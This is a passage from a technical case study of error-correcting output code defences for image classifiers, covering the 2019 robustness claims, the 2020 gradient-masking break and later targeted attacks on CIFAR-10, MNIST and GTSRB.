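where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. An attacker who needs to move the logits by a distance D must change the input by at least D/‖J‖. Verma and Swami assumed that ‖J‖ is about the same for softmax and coded networks, which they had observed on several datasets. A larger D would then require a larger change to the image. One reviewer, whose comments NeurIPS published, agreed with the intuition and wrote that the separation "presumably" makes the attacker's task harder.

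The inference is valid if the bound on ‖J‖ holds all the way from the original image to the adversarial one. A bound at the original image alone is not enough, as results for the adversarially trained Inception v3 showed.

Scale can also make the comparison misleading. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten moves the logits of any two images ten times as far apart, but it also makes the Jacobian ten times as large, so the attacker needs exactly the same change to the pixels as before. The classifier's protection depends on the ratio of D to ‖J‖, so a code that increases both by the same factor adds no protection.

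More output bits can increase both the distance between codewords and the spectral norm ‖J‖ of the Jacobian of the bit logits with respect to the input. Suppose there are N bit logits, each with a gradient of length g. If the gradients are orthogonal, ‖J‖ equals g. If they all point in the same direction, ‖J‖ equals g√N. Assuming similar Jacobians therefore presupposes an answer to the question the argument is meant to settle, which is whether one change to the image can change many bits at once.

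A related problem with raw distance appears in work on faulty hardware. *Error Correction Output Codes for Robust Neural Networks against Weight-errors* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual intuition about codeword distance "somewhat imprecise". It shows that, in very wide networks whose weights have random Gaussian errors, robustness depends on the Euclidean distance between codewords divided by the square root of the code length. For codewords of +1s and −1s, this normalised distance is 2√(d/N), where d is the Hamming distance and N is the code length. It is about 1.41 for every Hadamard code, because d/N is always one half. Lengthening a Hadamard code from 16 to 64 bits therefore quadruples the Hamming distance but leaves the normalised distance unchanged. The theorem concerns errors in the weights, so it gives no guarantee against altered images, but it shows why counting differing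 bits can exaggerate the benefit of a longer code.

### What flipping several bits costs

Two simple calculations show when the codeword distance does protect against input changes. Both are illustrations and do not come from Verma and Swami.

Suppose the decoder rounds every output to +1 or −1 and picks the nearest codeword. Let rᵢ be the size of the smallest input change that makes bit i wrong, with rᵢ = 0 if it is already wrong. A code with minimum distance d corrects up to t = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ wrong bits. An input change smaller than the (t + 1)-th smallest rᵢ leaves at most t bits wrong, so the classifier still picks the correct class.

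A 16-bit Hadamard code has minimum distance d = 8, so it can correct t = 3 wrong bits. Suppose the four most fragile bits first flip at distances of 0.010, 0.012, 0.015 and 0.040 from the input. The classifier is then safe up to 0.040. If the fourth bit instead flips at 0.016, the guarantee ends there. A code can thus compensate for a few fragile bits, but not for bit classifiers that are all fragile. The guarantee may be pessimistic, because the attacker needs a single change that flips enough bits at once, and the smallest change that flips a bit could differ from bit to bit.

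This bound does not apply to Verma and Swami's soft decoder, which also counts changes too small to flip a bit's sign. In the eight-bit code, suppose an image of class 1 gives tanh outputs of −1 in bit 2, 0.3 in bits 4, 6 and 8, and 1 elsewhere. Only one bit has the wrong sign, so the rounding decoder returns class 1. But the outputs have a correlation of 3.9 with class 1's codeword and 4.1 with class 2's, so the soft decoder returns class 2.

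For the second calculation, suppose every bit logit is a linear function of the pixels and every bit is the same L2 distance r from flipping. An attacker who wants to flip k bits can do it with a single step of length r if the bits' gradients all point in the same direction. If the gradients are orthogonal, the attacker needs a step of length r along each one, and by Pythagoras' theorem these add up to a change of length r√k. For four bits, that is 2r, twice the change needed when the gradients are aligned.

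Between these extremes, let every two gradients have the same cosine similarity c. The smallest change that flips k bits then has length

r · √( k / (1 + (k − 1)c) )

With c = 0.5, flipping four bits takes a perturbation of size 1.26r, which is much closer to the aligned case than to the orthogonal one. The required size stays below r/√c no matter how many bits the attacker has to flip. This limit is 1.41r for c = 0.5 and about 3.2r for c = 0.1. Moderate alignment between the bit classifiers therefore removes most of the benefit of a long code.

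The factor √k also depends on the norm. If each bit responds to a different set of pixels, the bits' gradients are orthogonal. But an L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can change every set at once, and flipping k bits requires no larger a budget than flipping the hardest one. Verma and Swami's inequality uses Euclidean lengths, whereas many of their tests limited the L∞ norm.

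Real networks are not linear, and their bits are not equally far from flipping. Still, the calculation shows that one would have to measure how similar the gradients of different bits are along the path of the attack. Verma and Swami noted that a loss often rises fastest in directions that affect several correlated logits, so common attacks exploit the correlation even when they are not designed to. They expected separate networks to reduce this correlation.

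### Columns that nearly repeat

Bit classifiers that learn the same split of the classes are likely to have similar gradients, so the distance between columns matters against an attacker too. Verma and Swami said column separation was desirable but did not optimise it. When a Hadamard matrix had more rows than there were classes, they used the first ten rows and left the correlation between columns to future work.

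The effect of this cut depends on which Hadamard matrix they used. The paper does not name the construction, and Tramèr and colleagues, who worked from the code, set it aside as unimportant for understanding the defence. The standard method for lengths that are powers of two is Sylvester's, which *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026) still uses for object detection and for labelling images pixel by pixel. It builds a matrix of twice the size from four copies of the previous one, H, with the signs reversed in the bottom-right copy:

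H H
H −H

The 16-bit matrix thus consists of four copies of the eight-bit one, with every sign reversed in the bottom-right copy. With ten classes, only two of the bottom eight rows remain, so columns j and j + 8 agree on eight classes and differ on two. The table shows four of the sixteen columns.

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
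| Bit 9 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | − |
| Bit 2 | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Bit 10 | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | + |

The numbers along the top are the classes. Bit 1 is constant, as in the eight-bit code. Bit 9 separates the last two classes, which in CIFAR-10 are ships and trucks, from all the others. Bits 2 and 10 have the same training target for 80% of the images if the classes are equally common.

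Any two codewords still differ in eight positions. But the codewords for the first eight classes are the eight-bit code written twice, so the positions where any two of them differ form four pairs of near-duplicates. If the two bits of a pair always fail together, two failed pairs are enough to produce a tie, just as two failed bits are in a code with a distance of four.

Longer Sylvester codes are worse in this respect. The first ten rows of the 32-bit matrix repeat the 16-bit code twice, and those of the 64-bit matrix repeat it four times. The distances rise to 16 and 32 only because columns are copied, and the codes contain two and four constant columns respectively. Copies of a column trained in different networks may still make different errors, as ordinary networks in a voting ensemble do, but they are trained on the same task. A different Hadamard matrix, or a better choice of ten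 rows, could avoid some of this.

Philippon and Gagné generated 16-bit codewords at random for ten classes and accepted a codebook only if every two rows differed in at least eight positions and every two columns in at least three. They also required each column to differ in at least three positions from the complement of every other column. Sylvester's code cut to ten classes would fail, since its paired columns differ in only two. The column conditions were looser for longer codes, and at 64 bits a difference in one position was enough.

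### Random errors and chosen errors

Coding theory assumes that noise does not depend on the message. Suppose each bit has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. A 16-bit Hadamard code, which corrects up to three errors, would then have more than three in only 0.7% of cases. A 32-bit code with a distance of 16, which corrects up to seven, would have more than seven in 0.014% of cases. These probabilities do not apply to an attacker who can choose which bits to flip. Verma and Swami conceded in a footnote that adversarial perturbations are not random, but maintained that the analogy was useful.

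The analysis by Kumoi and colleagues shows how much can be proved about the random case. In their basic model, the noise in each bit classifier's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of 1 and 0) is Gaussian, with mean zero and the same variance σ² for every bit, and it is independent from bit to bit. The decoder multiplies the predicted probabilities of the bits in each codeword and picks the class with the largest product. With M classes and minimum distance d, the excess error over the best possible classifier is then at most

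(M − 1) · e^(−κd)

where κ is larger when the noise is small and the most probable class has a clear lead. For general codes, the proof needs a further condition on the class probabilities. A lower bound shows that distance is also necessary. If the codewords of the two most probable classes are only a bounded distance apart, the excess error does not vanish, no matter how many classifiers one adds.

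For one family of codes, Kumoi and colleagues found the exact rate at which the error falls, which they call the reliability function. A code in this family contains every split of the classes into n on one side and the rest on the other, with n at least 2. If the two most probable classes have probabilities θ₁ and θ₂, the rate per unit of distance is

E = (1/(8σ²)) · ln²( θ₁(1 − θ₂) / ((1 − θ₁)θ₂) )

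With θ₁ = 0.5, θ₂ = 0.25 and σ = 1, E is 0.15, so each extra position of distance reduces the error by about 14% in the long run. The formula holds in the limit as the number of classes grows. The exact rate for Hadamard codes is an open problem. With ten classes there are at most 511 different useful columns, so the distance cannot grow indefinitely.

When the noise is correlated, an effective distance replaces the Hamming distance. Noise that affects all bit classifiers equally does no harm because it cancels when the decoder compares classes. Noise attached to individual classes limits the effective distance. This helps explain why the code with the greater Hamming distance did slightly worse on CIFAR-100, since its average effective distance was at most 1.04 times that of the other code. The model did not correctly predict how much worse the code did.

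None of these results covers an adversary, because the noise in the model does not depend on the codewords. Distance helps because the true class's lead over a rival is a sum over the d positions where their codewords differ. If each position contributes about the same amount, the lead grows in proportion to d, while independent noise in those positions partly cancels and grows only as √d. Quadrupling the distance therefore quadruples the lead but only doubles the noise.

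An attacker would push all d positions where the codewords differ against the true class, so the combined effect would grow in proportion to d, just as the lead does. He would therefore need the same shift per bit at a distance of 32 as at a distance of 8. Whether a small change to the pixels can shift every bit that much depends on the gradients of the trained networks. The theory does not model these gradients, and only an attack on the actual classifier can test whether such a change is possible.

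## The 2019 results and the attack that overturned them in 2020

Verma and Swami ran white-box attacks on seven of their own networks and compared them with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.031, Verma and Swami's 32-bit model classified 57.4% of images correctly under PGD, against 47.0% for the adversarially trained network. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the coded classifier's accuracy to under 5% at the same budget.

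### The models and the attacks

Verma and Swami changed the output step by step across seven models, all trained without adversarial training. The Softmax model is an ordinary network. Logistic keeps the one-hot codewords but uses the correlation decoder, and Tanh16 replaces them with a 16-bit Hadamard code. LogisticEns10 returns to one-hot codewords but divides the ten outputs between two separate networks. The three TanhEns models combine a Hadamard code of 16, 32 or 64 bits with four separate networks.

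PGD had a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10. The blind-spot attack multiplies every pixel by a constant, here 0.8, then runs the C&W attack on the result. The distributionally adversarial attack (DAA) follows gradients much as PGD does, and in mid-2019 it was at or near the top of public leaderboards for attacks on Mądry and colleagues' networks. The tables give the percentage of images that each model classified correctly. A dash means Verma and Swami did not run the test.

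MNIST:

| Model | No attack | PGD | C&W | Blind-spot | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.2 | 8.2 | 54 | 18 | – |
| Logistic | 99.3 | 9.3 | 66 | 21 | – |
| Tanh16 | 99.3 | 42.1 | 79 | 32 | – |
| LogisticEns10 | 99.3 | 38.2 | 88 | 48 | – |
| TanhEns16 | 99.5 | 92.9 | 100 | 100 | 92.3 |
| TanhEns32 | 99.5 | 89.8 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Adversarial training | 98.5 | 92.5 | 84 | 52 | 88.8 |

CIFAR-10:

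| Model | No attack | PGD | C&W | Blind-spot | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.4 | 7.0 | 8 | 4 | – |
| Logistic | 86.5 | 6.0 | 14 | 10 | – |
| Tanh16 | 86.6 | 9.9 | 8 | 10 | – |
| LogisticEns10 | 87.7 | 10.0 | 24 | 14 | – |
| TanhEns16 | 88.8 | 51.5 | 76 | 76 | 51.4 |
| TanhEns32 | 89.1 | 57.4 | 78 | 77 | 53.9 |
| TanhEns64 | 89.6 | 60.1 | 76 | 76 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial training | 87.1 | 47.0 | 8 | 0 | 44.7 |

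The coded models also seemed to have no drawbacks. They were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered images, and the largest one for CIFAR-10 had 3.3 million weights, compared with 45.9 million in the adversarially trained network. They were quick to train because no attacks had to be generated during training.

Almost all of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from combining the code with separate networks. Under PGD, a 16-bit code in a single network raised accuracy from 6.0% to 9.9%, dividing the one-hot outputs between two networks raised it to 10.0%, and making both changes raised it to 51.5%. This pattern fits the theory that distance between codewords helps only if the bits do not fail together. But it would also appear if the combined models happened to block the attack in a way the simpler ones did not.

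Longer codes helped on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, where the 32-bit model did worse than the 16-bit one under PGD. Verma and Swami said one might expect gains to diminish as the code grows relative to the number of classes.

Verma and Swami added the CIFAR-10 results during peer review. According to the published reviews, two of the three reviewers had asked about CIFAR-10, and one of them also wanted stronger attacks than PGD and C&W. Verma and Swami supplied both, and the two reviewers raised their scores. One of them called a result of 55% under DAA, against 44% for adversarial training, "a big improvement", and the meta-review also singled out the new CIFAR-10 results. None of the reviewers mentioned gradient masking. Adding DAA was a weak check, because misleading gradients are likely to make it fail along with PGD.

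### An attack that should have succeeded

The C&W results already gave reason to doubt the evaluation. The original attack has no perturbation budget, so it should fool any classifier on practically every image. Carlini and Wagner's own targeted version had done so on an undefended MNIST network. In Verma and Swami's test, the attack failed on 54% of the images for an undefended MNIST network, even though any wrong class counted as success.

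They give no budget for C&W in their tables, and may have counted only small changes as successes or run the search for too few steps. Either way, the coded models' 100% accuracy on MNIST was measured with an attack that often failed even against undefended models. The C&W and blind-spot figures for both datasets are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 images.

On CIFAR-10 the attack reduced accuracy to 8% on both the Softmax model and the adversarially trained one, but only to between 76% and 78% on the coded models. If the attack had no limit on perturbation size, its failure to succeed every time is one of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018.

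Verma and Swami's tables also contain no attack that could have exposed masking directly. All the adversarial examples came from white-box attacks that follow gradients. The tables include no transfer attack from another model and no attack that uses only the predicted class, although Carlini and colleagues had asked for both in their 2019 checklist. The tests with random noise could not fill this gap. On MNIST, with noise of up to 1 in each pixel, TanhEns16 kept 82.7% accuracy, but the undefended network also kept 78.5%.

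### The budget curve and the grey image

Verma and Swami considered gradient masking and gave two reasons for ruling it out. One was that the defence changes only the output code and otherwise uses standard parts. That is not a strong argument, because defensive distillation also used only standard parts, and its gradients vanished.

Verma and Swami's other reason was a plot of accuracy against perturbation budget. They attacked a random sample of 200 test images with PGD at increasing budgets, up to 1.0 on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. They wrote that the coded models' rapid drop to near-zero accuracy as the budget grew was "crucial evidence" of genuine robustness. They reasoned that if the attack had been following useless gradients, a larger budget would not have helped it.

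Verma and Swami also noted that the coded models did better than the adversarially trained ones at every budget above 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues had trained their networks at those budgets, so Verma and Swami concluded that the robustness of their own models was not tied to a particular budget. But gradient masking could produce the same result, because an attack with poor gradients needs a larger budget to fool a model.

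Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the curve. At a budget of 0.5 the defence still had nearly 40% accuracy, which they called a "tell-tale sign" of gradient masking. They do not name the dataset, but only the MNIST curve extends to that budget.

To see why 40% is impossible, one has to know the scale of the pixels. In Verma and Swami's experiments a pixel value lies between 0 and 1. A budget of 0.5 therefore allows the attacker to move every pixel of every image to exactly 0.5:

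|p − 0.5| ≤ 0.5 for every p between 0 and 1

The result is the same uniform grey image whatever the original was. The classifier has to assign this image to some class, say the digit 1, which makes it an adversarial example for every test image that does not show a 1. True robust accuracy at this budget therefore cannot exceed the assigned class's share of the test set. The most common digit in the MNIST test set is 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 images, so the limit is at most 11.35%.

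The small sample does not explain the difference. A random sample of 200 images should contain about 23 images of the digit 1, give or take four or five. An accuracy of nearly 40% means that nearly 80 images survived the attack, and for more than 50 of them PGD missed an adversarial example that existed within the budget. This argument depends on the pixel scale, because the same budget would be too small to see on a scale from 0 to 255, but it does not depend on the code, the network or the decoder.

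Verma and Swami mention the grey image and write that accuracy on MNIST should drop at a perturbation size of around 0.5, which can erase the digit. They checked that the curve falls near this point, but not whether it falls to the level the grey image implies. A falling curve is weak evidence, because measured accuracy can fall and still be much too high.

Their test would have given a correct figure if it had also submitted the grey image and counted an image as robust only when the classifier gave the right label for both the PGD result and the grey image. This takes one extra evaluation of the network and lowers the accuracy at a budget of 0.5 to at most the share of images in a single class.

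The argument shows that PGD failed on MNIST at a budget of 0.5. It doesn't limit the accuracies possible at the smaller budgets in the tables. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can raise black pixels only to 0.3 and lower white ones only to 0.7, which leaves a faint but readable digit. But the PGD figures in the tables came from the same attack on the same models, so they needed to be rechecked.

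Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, described a more recent defence from a leading computer security conference. Figures in the defence's own paper showed that its claims were mathematically impossible. The evaluation code contained a bug, and changing one line reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

### Where the gradient disappears

After seeing the curve, Tramèr and colleagues read the defence's code to find out what was blocking the attack. They found a long chain of functions between the outputs of the networks and the loss. With the tanh function of the Hadamard models, it runs as follows:

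logits → tanh → correlation with each codeword → log → softmax → log → loss

The exponential in softmax undoes the first logarithm. If the correlations of two classes are 12 and 4, taking logarithms and applying softmax gives 12/16 and 4/16, or 0.75 and 0.25, the same probabilities as Verma and Swami's decoder formula. The second logarithm comes from the cross-entropy loss. This chain of operations computes the loss correctly in exact arithmetic, but computers keep only a limited number of digits, and Tramèr and colleagues called the computation "exceptionally numerically unstable".

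To find how the loss depends on a pixel, the attacker works backwards through the chain and multiplies the slopes of the steps, so one zero slope makes the product zero. A zero slope is most likely at tanh, which flattens out when its input is large. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², and software normally computes it from the rounded value of tanh. The table compares the true slope with the slope computed in 32-bit arithmetic.

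| Logit | tanh | True slope | Slope in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.99991 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 |
| 8 | 0.9999998 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 0.999999996 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |

At a logit of 10, tanh differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁹. The largest 32-bit number below 1 differs from 1 by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computer rounds tanh to 1 and calculates the slope as 1 − 1² = 0. The calculated slope is also 0 for every other logit above about 9 or below about −9.

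The exact zero matters for PGD with an L∞ budget because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. A slope of 8 × 10⁻⁹ would work as well as a slope of 1 if the computer preserved it. But when the slope is zero for every bit, the sign is also zero and no pixel moves. More steps do not help, and a random restart helps only if it lands where some of the logits are smaller.

The attack can stall even when some bits are not saturated. Suppose that all 16 bits of a Hadamard code have the right sign, 15 with logits of size 10 and the last with a logit of size 2. Only the last bit has a usable slope, so the attack follows the gradient of that bit alone. If the other logits stay large, the attack can flip the bit and push its logit beyond 9 on the wrong side, after which no gradient remains. The correlation with the true class has then fallen from 16 to 14, and no other class has more than 2,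 so the classifier still labels the image correctly.

The decoder causes another problem, which exact arithmetic would not remove. When the output matches a Hadamard codeword exactly, its correlation with every other codeword is 0, so the decoder's function max(u, 0) is evaluated at u = 0 for every other class. The slope is 0 on one side of that point and 1 on the other, so the software has to assign a value there. If that value is 0, the attacker gets no information about how to raise the score of any wrong class.

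The logarithm makes the problem worse because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity and its slope there is infinite. Zero times infinity is undefined, so a program that computes it returns an error value instead of a gradient. Programmers often avoid this by adding a tiny constant before taking the logarithm.

The flat region can also extend beyond the perfect output. In the eight-bit example, if the constant first bit of a class 1 image is slightly below 1 and the other bits are perfect, the correlations with all seven other codewords are below 0. The decoder then gives class 1 a probability of exactly 1, and small changes to the output do not alter that probability, so the loss is flat there.

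Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) independently ran into a related difficulty in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*. When they adapted the C&W attack to the code, they had to compute its margin from the correlations, which come after tanh and which they expected to respond less than logits to changes in the image. They also note that attacks on the final probabilities are prone to vanishing gradients.

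How much each of these effects contributed is unknown. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that they "suspected" the chain of functions, but they did not report how large the logits were or how often the slope was zero. Tanh16 has the same decoder and a 16-bit Hadamard code, yet PGD reduced its accuracy to 9.9% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the decoder alone was not always enough to stop the attack. Perhaps the separate networks produced larger logits than a single network did, but nobody seems to have published a measurement.

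### Repairing the gradients

Tramèr and colleagues included the defence in a study of thirteen defences from recent machine-learning conferences. They chose it to see whether it would hold up better than another ensemble of networks they had already broken. Their attack had two stages, and all the results are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

They began by removing the squashing function after each network and the logarithm that followed it. They also replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which compares the scores of two classes directly. For a code of +1s and −1s, if one drops the maximum with 0 as well, the score of class k is simply z·Cₖ, the correlation of the raw logits with its codeword. The lead of a wrong class i over the true class y is then

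z·Cᵢ − z·C_y = −2 · Σ C_yⱼ zⱼ

where the sum runs over the positions j in which the two codewords differ. In a 16-bit Hadamard code there are eight such positions. Each of the eight logits changes the lead with a slope of 2 in size, whether the logit is 2 or 10. The attacker can therefore see how to change a saturated bit just as well as an undecided one, and can work on all eight together.

This loss corresponds to a slightly different classifier from the real one. Suppose seven of the eight logits favour the true class by 10 each, and the eighth favours the wrong class by 80. Without tanh, the wrong class is ahead by 2 × (80 − 70) = 20. The real decoder limits each bit to a size of 1, so the seven correct bits outweigh the wrong one and it returns the true class. An attacker who uses such a loss therefore has to check every candidate image on the original classifier.

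The attackers left the squashing function out of the loss altogether, whereas Athalye and colleagues' BPDA would have kept it on the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues had seen that kind of shortcut fail badly, but it worked well enough here.

With these changes, the attack had usable gradients to follow, and the coded classifier's accuracy fell to less than 20%, down from the 57% that Verma and Swami had reported.

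### Searching longer

Tramèr and colleagues then replaced the single untargeted attack with a multi-targeted one, which aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn. They repeated every run five times from different random starting points. They also checked the image after each step and kept any version that fooled the model, even if a later step undid the success. Accuracy dropped to under 5%.

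This search is much larger than the first one. Each run had 100 steps, so five starts for each of nine targets allow up to 4,500 steps per image.

Separate targets help against a Hadamard code, plausibly because they keep the attack from changing direction halfway. All wrong codewords are equally far from the true one, so at the start no class stands out as the easiest to reach. In the 16-bit code, each wrong class differs from the true one in a particular set of eight bits, and the sets for two wrong classes share only four bits. An untargeted attack that switches classes halfway has therefore used part of its budget on bits that do not count towards the new class.

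Repairing the gradients accounts for at least 37 of the 57 points, and the longer search for at most the remaining 20. Tramèr and colleagues changed the loss function and removed the squashing function and the logarithm in the same stage, so it is not clear which change mattered most. They also did not report what the longer search would have achieved with the original gradients.

The C&W attack used in 2019 also has a margin loss, yet the coded models kept 76% to 78% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10. If Verma and Swami computed the margin from the model's final output, as standard attack software would, then changing the loss without removing the saturated steps was not enough to break the defense. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests limit the size of the perturbation differently.

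The other ensemble in the study, by contrast, did not appear to mask its gradients. It trained its networks to give diverse predictions, and the original tests had attacked it with only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues report that tripling the step size cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48% to 26%, at a perturbation budget of 0.01. Accuracy fell to 10% with 250 steps and to 7% with three repetitions per image. A different attack then succeeded on the remaining images. Nearly all of the drop came from a better search, and the gradients needed no repair.

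A single attack run with repaired gradients still left the output-code model classifying up to 20% of the images correctly, which suggests that the loss remained hard to optimize. Tramèr and colleagues asked, as an exercise for the reader, whether another loss function would bring accuracy below 5% with one untargeted run.

A similar defence studied by Tramèr and colleagues points to one candidate. It assigns each class a target vector and picks the class whose vector is closest to the network's output, much like an output code. Dividing the scores by a large constant, which had worked earlier against defensive distillation, lowered the defence's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. When Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised the distance to each wrong class's vector, accuracy fell below 0.5%. The equivalent attack on an output code would push the logits towards the codeword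 of a chosen class.

### Differences between the defence and its description

Tramèr and colleagues' attack paper describes a simpler defence than the one Verma and Swami built. It describes codewords of 0s and 1s and one classifier per bit, each separating a random half of the classes from the rest. Verma and Swami's TanhEns models use Hadamard codewords of +1s and −1s and only four networks. Zhang and colleagues, who rebuilt the defence, likewise describe a decoder that uses tanh, codewords of +1s and −1s, and a maximum with 0.

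Descriptions of the decoder also differ. Tramèr and colleagues base the decision on the distance between the output and each codeword. Their printed formula picks the largest distance, which must be a slip for the smallest. Their shorter conference version calls the decision a majority vote of the networks, but this cannot be meant literally, since a single bit does not identify a class.

For codewords of +1s and −1s, the distance rule is harmless, because it selects the same class as the correlation rule:

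‖s − Cₖ‖² = ‖s‖² + N − 2 s·Cₖ

Here s is the output after tanh and N is the length of the code. The first two terms are the same for every class, so the class with the smallest distance also has the largest correlation.

These simplifications probably do not affect the result, because the attackers had the source code of every defence they studied and diagnosed the problem from the code rather than the formula. They do not state which of the models they attacked, but the 57% they quote matches the figure for the 32-bit model.

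### What the attack left open

Before publication, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers who proposed each of the thirteen defences and offered them the adversarial examples. For twelve of the defences, the researchers replied and confirmed that the new results were accurate. The paper does not name the exception, so it does not show whether Verma and Swami agreed.

Under the repaired attack, the code has no measured advantage on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Its accuracy of under 5% is lower than the 7.0% that Verma and Swami measured for their undefended Softmax model, although they used a weaker attack. For MNIST, the grey image disproves the result at a budget of 0.5, but the attack paper neither confirms nor corrects the 92.9% at a budget of 0.3. It also gives no figures for smaller budgets, at which a code might still delay the first successful attack a little.

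Tramèr and colleagues wrote that some versions of the techniques they had broken might improve robustness, but that anyone who claims this needs a strong adaptive evaluation. Verma and Swami had suggested, but not tested, combining their code with adversarial training, which they believed would make "any other adversarial defense much stronger".

Tramèr and colleagues also raised the open question of what would happen if the classifier gave an answer only when all the bits matched a codeword, and rejected the input otherwise. In the 16-bit code, an attacker who wants a particular wrong class normally has to flip at least five of the eight bits that separate it from the true one. Under the stricter rule, the attacker would have to flip all eight and leave the other eight unchanged. The rule would also reject many unaltered images, about 15% of them if each bit had an independent 1% chance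 of being wrong.

All the attacks in this case study were untargeted, so any wrong class counted as a success. Zhang and colleagues objected that this makes the attacker's task easier. A code might still prevent an attacker from obtaining a specific wrong class, such as having a stop sign classified as a speed-limit sign.

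## Targeted attacks and the use of low confidence as a warning, 2020 to 2026

In October 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an output code makes it harder to make a network give a particular wrong answer. Their targeted attack succeeded on nearly every CIFAR-10 image, though it changed the images somewhat more than an attack on an ordinary network did. They also tested whether, with these codes, a low class probability would reveal an attacked image.

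### Why the usual margin does not fit a code

The C&W margin loss compares the target class's logit with the largest other logit. This makes sense when each logit represents a class, as in a one-hot network. The logits of a coded network represent bits instead, so the fourth logit has no special connection with class 4.

Suppose an attacker wants class 4 in the eight-bit code above and uses the margin loss unchanged. A logit of 3 for bit 4 and logits of 2 for all the other bits satisfy the loss, because the fourth logit is the largest. But all eight logits are positive, so the decoder returns class 1.

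Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the logits with the correlations that the decoder compares. If ρₖ is the correlation of the output, after tanh, with the codeword of class k, the adapted attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · max( max[ρᵢ : i ≠ t] − ρₜ , −κ )

where c is the weight of the second term and κ the lead the attacker wants, as in the original attack. This margin is negative exactly when the decoder prefers the target class.

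### Pushing the worst bit

Zhang and colleagues noticed that an attack could change one bit of the output while the others hardly moved. They attributed this to the separate training of the bits, and designed a loss that works on one bit at a time:

‖δ‖ − c · min( 2t₁z₁, 2t₂z₂, …, 2t_N z_N, κ )

Here zᵢ is the logit of bit i, and tᵢ is bit i of the target codeword, either +1 or −1. The product tᵢzᵢ is positive if the logit has the sign the attacker wants. Only the smallest product counts, so each step works on the bit that is farthest from the target codeword.

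Suppose a class 1 image has logits 3, 1, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2.5 and 3, and the target is again class 4, whose codeword is + − − + + − − +. Bits 2, 3, 6 and 7 have the wrong sign for the attacker. Multiplying their logits by the target's signs gives −1, −4, −2 and −2.5, so the attack begins with bit 3. Once that logit falls below 2.5, bit 7 becomes the worst and the attack moves to it. With κ = 0, the loss stops pushing the logits when no bit has the wrong sign. A larger κ requires every logit to be on the target's side of zero by at least κ/2.

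Unlike the adapted C&W loss, this one contains neither tanh nor the decoder, so neither can flatten the gradient. Its drawback is that it targets the complete codeword, even though the decoder would return the target class with a few bits still wrong. The attack may therefore spend most of its effort on a bit that is hard to flip and did not need to be flipped.

The attack uses binary search to find a suitable weight c. Each round starts from the unaltered image and takes a set number of steps of fixed length. The attack checks the real classifier before each step and keeps the smallest change so far that produces the target class. The round's weight becomes the new lower limit for c if the round fails and the new upper limit if it succeeds. Until the first success, the attack multiplies c by ten after each round. After that, it tries the midpoint between the limits. For example, if c = 0.1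 fails and c = 1 works, the next value is 0.55.

The settings of this search made a large difference. The weakest settings allowed five rounds from a starting value of 0.0001 on two of the datasets, so c could never exceed 1. The strongest allowed ten rounds from 0.1, with 2,000 steps in each, and took about 800 seconds to attack one CIFAR-10 image on a single graphics card.

### How often the attacks reached their target

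Zhang and colleagues gave each bit of the code its own branch of a VGG-16 network, an image classifier with 16 layers. The branches shared the first six layers, so they were less independent than fully separate networks. They used 16-bit Hadamard codes for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For GTSRB, the road-sign dataset, they kept the 32 classes with the most examples and used a 32-bit code. On unaltered images, the coded networks had error rates of 2.1% on MNIST, 13.9% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on GTSRB.

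They attacked 300 random test images from each dataset, choosing a random target class for each. The table gives the percentage of images that were classified as their target class at the strongest setting.

| Dataset | Worst-bit attack, coded network | Adapted C&W, coded network | C&W, one-hot network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6 | 92.6 | 100 |
| GTSRB | 93.3 | 42.3 | 81.5 |
| MNIST | 72.3 | 57.6 | 78 |

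On GTSRB, the code seems to protect 58% of the images when tested only with adapted C&W, compared with 18% for the one-hot network, but it protects only 7% against the worst-bit attack. Zhang and colleagues also ran LOTS, an older attack that moves the logits towards those of real images from the target class. LOTS stopped at 42% on GTSRB, roughly matched the worst-bit attack on CIFAR-10 and did slightly better than it on MNIST.

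The 5.7-point gap on MNIST could be chance. A figure such as 81.5% cannot come from 300 images, so the one-hot tests probably used 200. With samples of these sizes, the gap is about 1.5 standard errors. The attack was also still improving, as its success rate on MNIST rose from 64.6% to 72.3% when the step limit doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 and the search started from a larger weight.

A later attack removed most of the remaining doubt. Tondi and Barni, two of the four researchers in the 2020 study, also worked on *JMA*, which replaces the worst-bit rule with a calculation of cost. If J is the Jacobian of the logits, the smallest change to the pixels that moves the logits by a chosen amount d has a squared length of about

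‖δ‖² = dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d

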